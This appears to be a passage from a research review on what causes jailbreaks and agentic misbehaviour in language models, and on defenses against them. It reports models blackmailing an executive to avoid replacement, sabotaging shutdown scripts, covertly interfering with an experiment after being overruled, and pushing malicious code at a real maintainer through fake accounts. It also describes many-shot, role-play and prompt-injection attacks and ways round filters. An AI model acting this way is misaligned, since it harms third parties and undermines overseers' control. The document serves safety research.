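Other studies point to the same positions. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs of harmfulness are much clearer at the template tokens than in the text it is generating. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the request's tokens matter most in early layers, while the template tokens matter more in the middle layers. A jailbreak can therefore depend on hundreds of prompt tokens but affect the model's behavior through only a few positions.

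### The first tokens of the answer

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found a similar concentration in what the model writes. It showed, mainly in Llama-2 and Gemma models, that safety training changes the model's behavior mostly over the first few tokens of the response. A response that begins with a refusal usually continues as one, but if something makes it begin with agreement, the model often goes on to comply.

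*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on how training works. Safety training often raises the probability of an example refusal one token at a time. If the model already gives the correct next token a probability of p, training pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose that before safety training, the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, so 1 − p is 0.98. After several words of refusal, the refusal is already likely to continue, and the next word might have a probability of 0.95. There 1 − p is only 0.05, so training mostly changes the opening.

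Lyu and colleagues' proof assumes that the later probabilities come close to 1. In the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability rose sharply after the first few tokens, but only to about 0.5. They point out that this is high for ordinary language, where many wordings mean the same thing, but it still leaves a push of roughly 0.5 on later tokens, which is far from negligible. The argument is therefore better at explaining why training favors early tokens than why later ones would hardly change. They also show that harmful text appearing well into a refusal can turn the rest of the answer harmful, so the opening isn't the only vulnerable place.

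Later work suggests that the pattern comes from the training method. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), reordering the training examples suppressed unsafe text almost three times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens of the response, and attacks on the opening became less effective. But in October 2026, *ShallowDefend* still described the safety training of current models as shallow. Its method has the model assess the request before deciding how to respond, which spreads the effect of training over the whole assessment.

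Even in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, internal activity at the first thinking token often predicts whether the model will refuse. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) trained a simple probe on this activity in four open reasoning models. Given one prompt that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, the probe ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time, while the first word itself predicted almost nothing.

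They also cut the thinking off at various points and had the model finish eight times from each point. They measured how much the eight answers disagreed with 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals. This is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. Its average was already below 0.2 after 20% of the thinking, so most of the reasoning did little to change the outcome.

The outcome can be predicted early in the response, but it may still depend on the whole prompt rather than a few tokens, because the model has processed all of the prompt by the time it produces its first thinking token. Ri and colleagues found that the probe's accuracy was poor for most of the prompt and jumped near the end. A probe also shows only that the information is present, and many prompts may be easy to classify.

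### When examples accumulate

One kind of jailbreak relies openly on quantity. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) filled prompts with up to hundreds of examples of an assistant behaving badly. A few examples usually achieved little, but the attack grew more effective with their number, following a power law. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In its simplest form the law is

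−log p(n) = C × n^(−α)

where p(n) is the probability of the harmful response after n examples, and C and α depend on the model and the task.

With made-up values of C = 8 and α = 0.5, the probability is 0.03% after one example, 14% after 16 and 61% after 256. Deleting one of the 256 examples would lower it by about 0.06 percentage points, and deleting half of them would lower it to 49%. The cause is diffuse and quite redundant, since no single example matters much and removing many of them helps less than one might hope.

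In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025), Kim, Lee and colleagues tested prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and concluded that the length of the context matters more than its content. Repeated examples could jailbreak a model, and so could random filler text. If so, many-shot attacks may get stronger because the prompt gets longer, rather than because the examples add evidence about how to behave.

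Success did not always rise with the number of examples, either. On one of their datasets, Llama-3.1-70B gave harmful answers 61% of the time after one example, 2% after 16 and 88% after 128. Llama-3.1-8B went from 30% after one example to zero after 16, and stayed at zero up to 128. The power law describes the probability of a particular harmful response, which can increase steadily and still be too low for the model to produce it. That may reconcile the two sets of results for the smaller model, but it also makes the law a poor predictor of how often an attack succeeds.

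A small input can also counteract the combined effect of many others. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) found that adding a single example of safe behavior at the end of the prompt substantially reduced the success of many-shot attacks. Position seems to matter here too, since the added example is among the last things the model reads before it answers.

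### Which family matters for current models?

Fluent prompts are probably a greater concern than optimized strings, although no 2026 evaluation appears to compare the two directly on the strongest models. Fluent prompts don't require access to a model's weights, but the search for an optimized string normally uses them, and companies keep the weights of their best systems private. An attacker can try strings found on an open model, but *AttnGCG* (2024) reported that its strings transferred poorly to GPT-4o and the Gemini 1.5 models, the newest at the time.

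Role-play prompts also remain effective on fairly recent open models. Chowdhury and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B, with its thinking mode off, refused 99.4% of the harmful requests in a standard set without role-play and none with it. The requests without role-play also lacked a short system message telling the model to be helpful, so role-play may not explain the entire drop. The test of the eight combinations did not have this problem.

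The start of the response remains a weak point too. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested text meant to steer a model's reasoning toward compliance. The text failed to get past the models' safety training when it was placed at the end of the prompt, but at the start of the response it increased harmful output by 41.4% in fast-thinking mode and 34.6% in slow-thinking mode. Some commercial services let users write the beginning of the response, so this weakness is not limited to open models. The steering text was not an optimized string, so its failure in the prompt is weak evidence of how well optimized strings work today.

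## When an agent misbehaves without being attacked, which parts of its context matter?

Even without an attacker, an agent doing an ordinary job for a developer can take a harmful step that nobody asked for. The possible causes in its context are the facts of the situation, the instructions it is trying to follow and the record of what it has already done. Researchers edit one of these, rerun the scenario many times and compare the rates of harm. This applies the swap test to whole passages instead of single tokens.

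### Two motives for blackmail

The best-known experiment of this kind is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), which had 16 models from several companies manage email at a fictional firm. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. In the main version, the model also had the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness, which conflicted with the firm's new strategy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

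The experiments then took away one motive or both:

| | The model faces replacement | No replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Goals conflict | Blackmail in up to 96% of runs | Every model leaked secret documents at least sometimes |
| Goals agree | Most models still blackmailed | No model blackmailed |

Either motive could therefore be enough for a harmful act, and removing both ended the blackmail. The two motives are close to redundant causes, so a test that removed only the goal conflict would understate its importance. But the test of goal conflict alone measured leaking instead of blackmail, so we can't use these results to divide the 96% blackmail rate between the two motives.

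The affair is also a cause, since a model can't blackmail anyone without something to threaten them with. So blackmail roughly requires a motive and a means, and either of two motives is enough. The scenario also ruled out most harmless ways for the model to get what it wanted and placed the useful facts close together, which the researchers acknowledge may have made blackmail more likely. Explicit instructions against such behavior lowered the rates, but not to zero.

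### Shutdown and an unclear instruction

Sometimes an unclear instruction explains what looks like a motive. In a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, models worked through a series of math problems. Partway through, they received a warning that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut down the machine, along with a request to allow this. Some models, notably OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the script and carried on, which could easily be read as self-preservation.

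In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, offered another explanation, that the model had conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and hadn't been told which mattered more. Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning was about completing the task. When they added a statement that allowing shutdown took priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all complied consistently.

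The edit left the threat of shutdown in place, so a model that resisted in order to survive would have had as much reason to resist as before. This is evidence against a strong survival drive in these models, though they could still have a weak one that a clear order overrides.

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, found that several models, including Grok 4, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism despite explicit instructions not to interfere, in some settings up to 97% of the time. Wording and position both affected compliance. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

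### Sixteen edits and one prohibition

The most detailed scenario edits so far are based on a real incident. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data (the "flag") from a simulated network. The model had live internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. It tried to get malicious code into software maintained by a real person unconnected to the exercise, and created fake accounts to pressure this maintainer into accepting it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), by UK AISI, reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

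To find out why, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the worst run from just before the model submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, software periodically replaces an agent's history with a summary to save space. The researchers edited this summary to change what the model appeared to have learned earlier, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access generated the results of its actions.

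They first replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "personas" for the maintainers. Then they made up to 16 further edits, chosen at random, with 25 runs at each of nine levels from no edits to all 16. Among other things, the edits established that:

- the model was on the live internet, and the maintainer's account was much older than the exercise;
- the maintainer's only link to the exercise was a coincidence of names, and the maintainer was outside its authorized targets;
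- the attack would affect real people and would not bring the model any closer to the flag.

The edits did not lower the attack rate. Even with all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. They did change its answers to direct questions. After about four edits, it said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. The model could therefore use the information to answer questions, but the information did not change what it did when it resumed the task.

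Next, Järviniemi and colleagues kept the 16 edits and added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which also told the model to undo anything it had already done to the maintainers. The attack continued in 3 of 25 runs. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 4% and 30%, but the drop from 25 to 3 is too large to be due to chance.

The replays never tested the explicit prohibition without the 16 edits, so they don't show that the facts were irrelevant. The prohibition may have worked only because the facts backed it up. Its success also doesn't show that the lack of a prohibition caused the attack. An order to stop can override a behavior whatever its cause, just as rewriting training examples can change a trait that came from somewhere else.

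The model's own plan is a possible cause that also remained after all 16 edits. The edited summary still recorded that the model had begun to act against the maintainer, and its ranked list of next steps still included the malicious code change. Mythos 5 may have been following its own notes, regardless of what the surrounding text said about the target. The counts are at least compatible with this explanation. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about a fifth of the runs that started from the beginning, but it always continued the attack in the replays that started mid-attack with all 16 edits. This comparison is loose because the replays also counted preparing an attack as continuing it. Deleting the plan while keeping the facts would test the explanation directly.

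### Do the model's stated reasons matter?

Mythos 5 often said the maintainer was a legitimate target because the person was part of the simulation. Evidence against this belief did not reduce the attack rate, as it should have if the belief drove the attack. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in 90% of its answers, which is a poor reason because many human programmers keep such a file.

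As the attack went on, the model became more likely to state that the maintainer was simulated, but new evidence doesn't explain the change. Järviniemi and colleagues had another model assess what Mythos 5 had observed in 25 runs. The observations counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs and supported a link in only one. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model seems to reach whatever conclusion lets it carry on with the task. They suspect that training rewarded such reasoning because it helped models finish tasks, but they had no access to the training data.

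A false statement in the context may cause such a belief. In earlier incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. But Mythos 5 reached the same wrong conclusion in the AISI exercise, where the testers had enabled internet access on purpose, and it persisted even after the summary stated that the internet was live. So a misleading statement may encourage the belief, but the model can form it without one.

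Researchers can test a model's stated reasons directly by editing its written reasoning. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) cut the reasoning just before a chosen sentence and had the model continue many times. They compared the final answers when the sentence was kept with those when the model wrote something different in its place. This gives the average causal effect of a sentence instead of a token. If 60 of 100 continuations end in blackmail with the sentence and 57 of 100 without it, the estimated effect is 3 percentage points, which is well within chance. On math problems, a few sentences had much larger effects than the rest, typically those that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step.

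Redundancy can also hide the effect of removing a thought, because the model may generate it again two sentences later. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues dealt with this by resampling repeatedly until the idea no longer came back. Some planning statements were hard to remove this way, but removing them had large effects.

They applied the method to the blackmail scenario and found that the model's sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether it went on to blackmail. This is consistent with the finding that a threat of replacement can lead to blackmail, because the threat is in the prompt and can affect the decision without acting through those sentences.

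Their experiments with hints suggest how that can happen. When a prompt included a hint toward one answer to a question, the model often moved toward that answer without mentioning the hint. The researchers pasted progressively longer pieces of the resulting reasoning into a prompt without the hint and had the model finish. The hinted answer became more likely as they pasted in more sentences, and no single sentence was responsible for the change. The hint had slightly influenced many small choices in the reasoning, so its effect remained after the researchers removed it.

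A single cause in the prompt, such as a hint, can therefore influence many sentences of the model's reasoning. Removing the hint before the model starts would stop its influence, but removing any one sentence of the reasoning afterwards would barely reduce it. The same may apply to a long-running agent, where an early misreading can shape hundreds of later notes and actions.

### A decisive cue, or a disposition that a cue sets off?

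These results have two possible explanations. A particular cue in the context may cause the misbehavior, in which case fixing that cue would solve the problem. Or training may have disposed the model to act badly in a certain kind of situation, which many different cues can trigger. Editing one model's context can't show which explanation is right, because both predict that some edits will change the rate of misbehavior. Changing the model while keeping the context the same helps distinguish them.

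Järviniemi and colleagues did this with 100 simulated security exercises, each starting from a summary of earlier failed attempts. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason its reasoning gave when it did not:

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
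| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

On the same scenarios, the rate ranges from 0% to 60% across models, so the context alone can't explain the attacks. Even models with a rate of zero may differ in why they held back. Opus 5.5 did so mostly because the attack was wrong, while GPT-5.5 did so mostly because the attack seemed too difficult, so it might attack an easier target. Newer models are not always safer. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found more attack activity in GPT-6 Astra than in the two earlier OpenAI models it tested.

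Covert sabotage shows a similar pattern. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed 12 models in a fictional AI laboratory where the agent had objected to an experiment and been overruled. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 did so once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs, although most sometimes intervened openly. Part of the gap may exist because the researchers had refined the scenario against a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro.

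Retraining also provides evidence for a disposition. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. If new training changes the behavior while the context stays the same, the earlier behavior depended on training as well as context. It is harder to establish which training data produced the behavior, though researchers have looked for the origin of a Gemini model's blackmail.

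The main complication is that models may recognize a test. If a model thinks its surroundings are simulated, it may attack because it expects nobody to be hurt, so the test overstates the danger. Suspecting a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend, probably has the opposite effect, because the model may behave well for that reason. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32% attack rate hard to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often.

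This leaves the improvement in newer Claude models unexplained. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. It also reports that they disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being evaluated. Järviniemi and colleagues say their data can't settle which explanation is right.

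Comparing runs by whether the model wrote that it was being tested gives only limited evidence about what caused its behavior. In the 2025 blackmail experiments, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro's sabotage rate hardly differed, at 7 of 12 runs with a stated suspicion and 4 of 8 without. Neither comparison is an experiment, because the runs were grouped by what the model wrote and not assigned at random. The resampling results also suggest that a remark about being tested may have little to do with the decision that follows it.

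A better test would change only the suspicion, for instance by making the scenario more realistic or by editing the model's internal activity. Without such a test, the evidence favors a mixed answer, in which both the model's disposition and its context matter. Mythos 5 seems to have had a strong disposition to finish the task, since it attacked despite 16 relevant facts, and most other models attacked much less in similar scenarios. But adding one section of text in the replays cut its attacks from 25 in 25 runs to 3.

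## When does screening or cutting the prompt prevent harm?

A defense that screens or alters prompts relies on an assumption about what causes the harm. A filter for strange text works only if the cause looks strange, and randomly damaging the prompt works only if the damage breaks the attack. The main defenses of 2023 were built around optimized strings, which look like gibberish and need nearly all of their tokens to work. These defenses are now mostly of historical interest, but they show clearly how a defense depends on the cause of the harm.

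### Strange text and fragile text

A perplexity filter measures how much a text surprises a language model. For a text of n tokens,

log perplexity = −(1/n) Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it)

Suppose the tokens of an ordinary request have an average negative log-probability of 1.4 (a probability of about one in four), and those of a gibberish string average 9.2 (one in 10,000). If a 20-token string follows a 180-token request, the whole prompt averages only (180 × 1.4 + 20 × 9.2)/200 = 2.2, which may not stand out. Checking the text in short windows solves this, because a window inside the string averages 9.2.

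Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested the plain and windowed filters on strings optimized against five open models. The windowed filter caught all of the strings, and the plain filter caught at least 99%. But the windowed filter also flagged 9% of ordinary instructions and the plain filter 6%, which is far too many if flagged prompts are rejected. An attacker could make the search favor fluent strings, but most of those strings did not work. Ten-token strings were the best compromise, since 52% of them worked and 32% passed the windowed filter.

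*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) relies instead on the fragility of optimized strings. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and collects the model's answers. If more than half are harmful, it returns a harmful one, and otherwise it returns a harmless one. With enough copies, the success rate of optimized strings fell from 98% to below 1% in Vicuna, and from 51% to below 1% in Llama-2.

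The vote helps only if most of the damaged copies fail. If there are ten copies and each still works 10% of the time, more than half will work in only about 0.01% of cases. If each still works 80% of the time, that figure rises to 97%. So voting almost eliminates an attack that rarely survives the damage, but makes one that usually survives more reliable. In tests with PAIR, an attack that produces fluent prompts, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29. It also harmed ordinary use, since changing 5% of the characters lowered Llama-2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 76.7% to 70.3%.

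SmoothLLM's mathematical guarantee assumes that an attack string always fails once a certain number of its characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) found in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* that this assumption rarely holds. In one of their fitted curves for Llama-2, the attack success rate fell from about 21% to 10% after ten changed characters, then leveled off near 4%. They instead allowed a small probability that the altered string still works, which gives a weaker but more realistic guarantee.

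Neither method has worked well against newer attacks. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) compared defenses of Llama-3-8B against nine kinds of attack. Attacks succeeded 23.7% of the time with no added defense and 23.9% with a perplexity filter, which stopped 38% of the optimized strings and none of the other prompts. SmoothLLM cut the success rate of optimized strings from 13% to 2%, but the average over all nine attacks rose to 30.3%. The whole increase came from one multi-message attack, whose success rate rose from 23% to 89%. Excluding that attack, the average was about 23% with SmoothLLM and 24% with no added defense.

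Perplexity's weakness as a detector is clearest on handwritten jailbreaks. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, measured how often a detector gives a jailbreak a more suspicious score than a harmless prompt. For handwritten jailbreaks that set the model's helpfulness against its safety training, perplexity did so 49% to 53% of the time, about the same as guessing.

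### Erase-and-check

A third method from 2023 gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attack being strange or fragile. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, assume that an attacker takes a harmful request and adds at most d tokens to the end. The defender doesn't know where the request stops, so the procedure tries every possibility:

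1. Check the whole prompt with a safety filter.
2. Delete the last token and check what remains.
3. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
4. Reject the prompt if the filter flagged any version.

The proof is short. Let P be the original request and α the added string, with a tokens, where a is at most d. After a deletions, the remaining text is exactly P. Since a ≤ d, the procedure always reaches this point. If the filter flags P, the procedure therefore rejects P + α, whatever α contains. Averaging over a set of harmful requests gives

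detection rate on P + α ≥ the filter's detection rate on P

The defender therefore needs to test the filter only on harmful requests with no added string. A filter built on Llama 2 detected 92% of 520 such requests, and a small classifier trained for the purpose detected all 120 in its test set. These rates are guaranteed minimums against every added string of up to d tokens. Without the erasing step, adding 20 optimized tokens made the small classifier miss every harmful request.

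For d = 20, the procedure needs 21 checks: one of the full prompt and one after each deletion. The cost rises quickly if the attacker can put tokens anywhere. In a prompt of 20 tokens, up to two of which might be additions, the defender must check

1 + 20 + (20 × 19)/2 = 211 versions.

If up to six of a prompt's 100 tokens could be additions, there are about 1.27 billion versions to check. Each check also gives the filter another chance to flag something harmless. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless texts, independently for each check, 21 checks would reject 2% of harmless prompts and 211 checks would reject 19%. Real errors overlap because the versions are so similar. With d = 20 and additions only at the end, the Llama 2 filter still accepted 97% of safe prompts.

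Kumar and colleagues also tested shortcuts that give up the guarantee. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions detected more than 90% of the optimized attacks. But both the full procedure and the shortcuts work only if the original request is somewhere in the prompt.

### When deleting tokens doesn't reveal the request

Deleting tokens can't recover the original request if an attacker has reworded it. Even when the request is intact, a role-play prompt may surround it with hundreds of tokens, far more than any practical deletion limit d. Randomly damaging the text doesn't help much either, since fluent text usually keeps its meaning after losing a few characters. A filter can still catch such a prompt by classifying its meaning, but that doesn't depend on removing tokens.

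A long conversation spreads the cause of unsafe behavior over many messages, each of which may be acceptable on its own. Three defenses that read the whole conversation had mixed results in *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails*. They cut one multi-turn attack's success rate from 23% to between 11% and 22%, but a more adaptive attack succeeded at least 95% of the time against each of them, compared with 91% against the model alone.

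An attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts that cause harm only together, once the model reassembles the request. Deleting any essential part would prevent the harm, but the defender has no reason to delete one, because neither the parts nor the shortened prompts look harmful.

This extra work can make the answers worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4 graduate-level science questions disguised by two attacks of this kind. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The drop depends on the attack, so attackers may find versions that reduce accuracy less.

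### Reading the prompt and answer together

Harmful content has to appear in the answer however an attacker arranges the prompt, so a classifier that reads answers can detect it without identifying which prompt tokens caused it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) uses two classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of permitted and forbidden content. The system refused 0.38% of real traffic and increased computing costs by 23%.

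Using separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer left a gap. An attacker could have the model answer in substitute terms that made sense only with the prompt, so neither text looked harmful by itself. Cunningham and colleagues closed much of this gap with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing.

The final version of the system works in two stages to save computation. A simple probe reads the model's internal activity at every token and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores. In training, the probe's scores were averaged over 16 consecutive tokens, so the probe is unlikely to be triggered by a single odd token and is suited to detecting harm that builds up over a passage.

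| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

A serious jailbreak here is one that answered more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The newer systems clearly use less compute, but the evidence that they are harder to break is weaker. If the final system were as easy to break as the separate classifiers, we would expect 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and would see one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 serious jailbreaks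 in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. That is better evidence of an improvement, though the questions and the rewards for testers changed partway through.

The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% also has more than one cause, since the rebuilt version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. In about 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody in the testing program found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against the final system. Experts outside the program did find such jailbreaks against the version with two exchange classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort.

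### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The software records which text came from the user and which came from outside, so the defender already knows partly where to look for the cause. Several 2026 defenses therefore measure how much the outside text contributed to an action before letting the agent take it.

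Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, do this with leave-one-out scores. When the agent proposes a sensitive action Y, such as sending a message, a smaller model scores each piece of context X:

score(X) = [ log P(Y | full context) − log P(Y | context without X) ] / number of tokens in Y

Suppose the action is 20 tokens long and has a log-probability of −4. Without the user's request, the log-probability falls to −6, and without a particular email, it falls to −44. Dividing each drop by the 20 tokens gives the request a score of 0.1 and the email a score of 2. By default, the defense activates whenever an outside passage scores higher than the user's request. Another model removes the instructions from that passage, the software hides the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading it, and the agent chooses again.

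Hiding the reasoning matters because the reasoning can still contain the injected instruction after the original text is gone. Without this step, the average attack success rate was 1.75% instead of 0.29%. On DoomArena, a harder test in which the attacker can read the conversation and adapt, CausalArmor cut the attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro from 89% to 4%. With the defense, the agent completed 71% of ordinary tasks instead of 74% and took 38% longer. A trained text classifier stopped nearly as many attacks, but the agent then completed only 55% of ordinary tasks.

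Removing one passage at a time can miss redundant causes, such as two emails that carry the same instruction. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might spread their influence over several passages to weaken the scores.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by weakening all the outside text at once. It rewrites the text to keep the facts but reduce its power to direct the agent, then reruns the current step with the same history. If the agent no longer proposes roughly the same action, the defense blocks the original action. In tests, fixed attacks never succeeded, and attacks optimized against the defense succeeded 6.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82% for other leading defenses. AttriGuard roughly doubled the number of tokens used and reduced completed tasks by about 3%.

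The more fundamental objection is that outside text often has to influence an action. If a user asks an agent to pay Alice without giving her account number, the agent must look it up. The number affects the payment, even though the user chose the recipient. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built 24 pairs of cases that differed only in whether such a detail came from the user or from a legitimate tool. They scored both cases in each pair with a reconstruction of CausalArmor's measure, because the original code was not available.

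Moving the detail to the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 pairs, with either of two scoring models. Actions the user had not authorized, such as paying Mallory instead of Alice, also looked more suspicious, but on average they changed the score less than moving the detail, which was harmless. A cutoff that avoided every false alarm would have missed most of the unauthorized actions.

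AttriGuard had a similar problem on these cases. It blocked 47% of authorized actions and 36% of unauthorized ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But in a separate test where agents ran 14 tasks to completion, it reduced unauthorized outcomes from 24.3% to 2.9% when outside text contradicted the user. So such a defense can prevent harm without reliably distinguishing authorized actions from unauthorized ones.

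Tests with fixed attacks can also make a defense look stronger than it is. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defenses for a small Qwen3 model, first with standard attacks and then with attacks adapted to each defense. The highest attack success rate, averaged over the defenses, rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. Some defenses that did well against the standard attacks let adaptive attacks succeed up to 50% of the time.

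Another approach limits what outside text can do, so nobody has to measure its influence. CaMeL (2025) plans the agent's actions before reading any outside material, but many tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to what it reads. In He and colleagues' tests, CaMeL stopped every fixed attack, but it reduced completed tasks by about 20% and used five times as many tokens.

### A limit on fast prompt filters

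Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that, for some models, no fast filter can recognize every dangerous prompt. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but can be solved only with a long computation, so they can hide a message from anyone who can't spend that long on it.

The argument starts with a program that writes varied, harmless prompts, using random bits to choose among them. An attacker replaces the random bits with a puzzle that hides a harmful instruction and looks random to anyone without time to solve it. The program still writes a harmless-looking prompt, but a model built for the purpose can recover the bits from it, solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. A filter without time to solve the puzzle cannot tell this prompt from an ordinary one. If it could, it could also tell the puzzle from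 random bits, which the argument assumes is impossible. No word or small group of words in the prompt carries the harm, so looking for suspicious tokens will not work.

The result depends on time-lock puzzles existing, which nobody has proved. The best-known construction would fail if someone found a fast way to factor very large numbers, though others rely on different problems. The theorem also shows only that such models exist. It doesn't show that today's chatbots are among them, and solving a long puzzle hidden in the choice of words would be an unusual ability for a model to have.

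Still, a weaker version of the effect occurs in real systems. Llama Guard 2, a filter with 8 billion parameters, missed 34% of 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Simple encodings raised this to between 66% and 88%. Many of the encoded prompts may be useless to an attacker, though, because the target model also has to decode them.

The theorem doesn't cover a filter with as much computing power as the model, because that filter could solve the puzzle too. It also doesn't cover a filter that can read the model's internal activity. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem for filters that read both the prompt and the answer. It holds even when the filter runs longer than the model, but only if the harm in an answer is hard to recognize, as in a business plan whose bad effects appear years later. Detailed instructions for making a weapon are much easier to recognize as harmful, and Anthropic's final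 system also uses a probe inside the model, so neither theorem rules out that the system could work.

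## How many poisoned examples does it take to plant a behavior?

The defenses above screen what a finished model reads and writes. An attacker can also interfere earlier, by adding examples to the model's training data. Researchers call this poisoning, and they call the planted behavior a backdoor if it appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

Earlier studies usually described poisoning attacks by the share of the training data that the attacker controlled, for example 0.1%. This made large models look fairly safe, because developers train larger models on more text, and 0.1% of that text soon becomes more than anyone could plausibly plant.

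### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb for efficient training, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and trained every combination three times.

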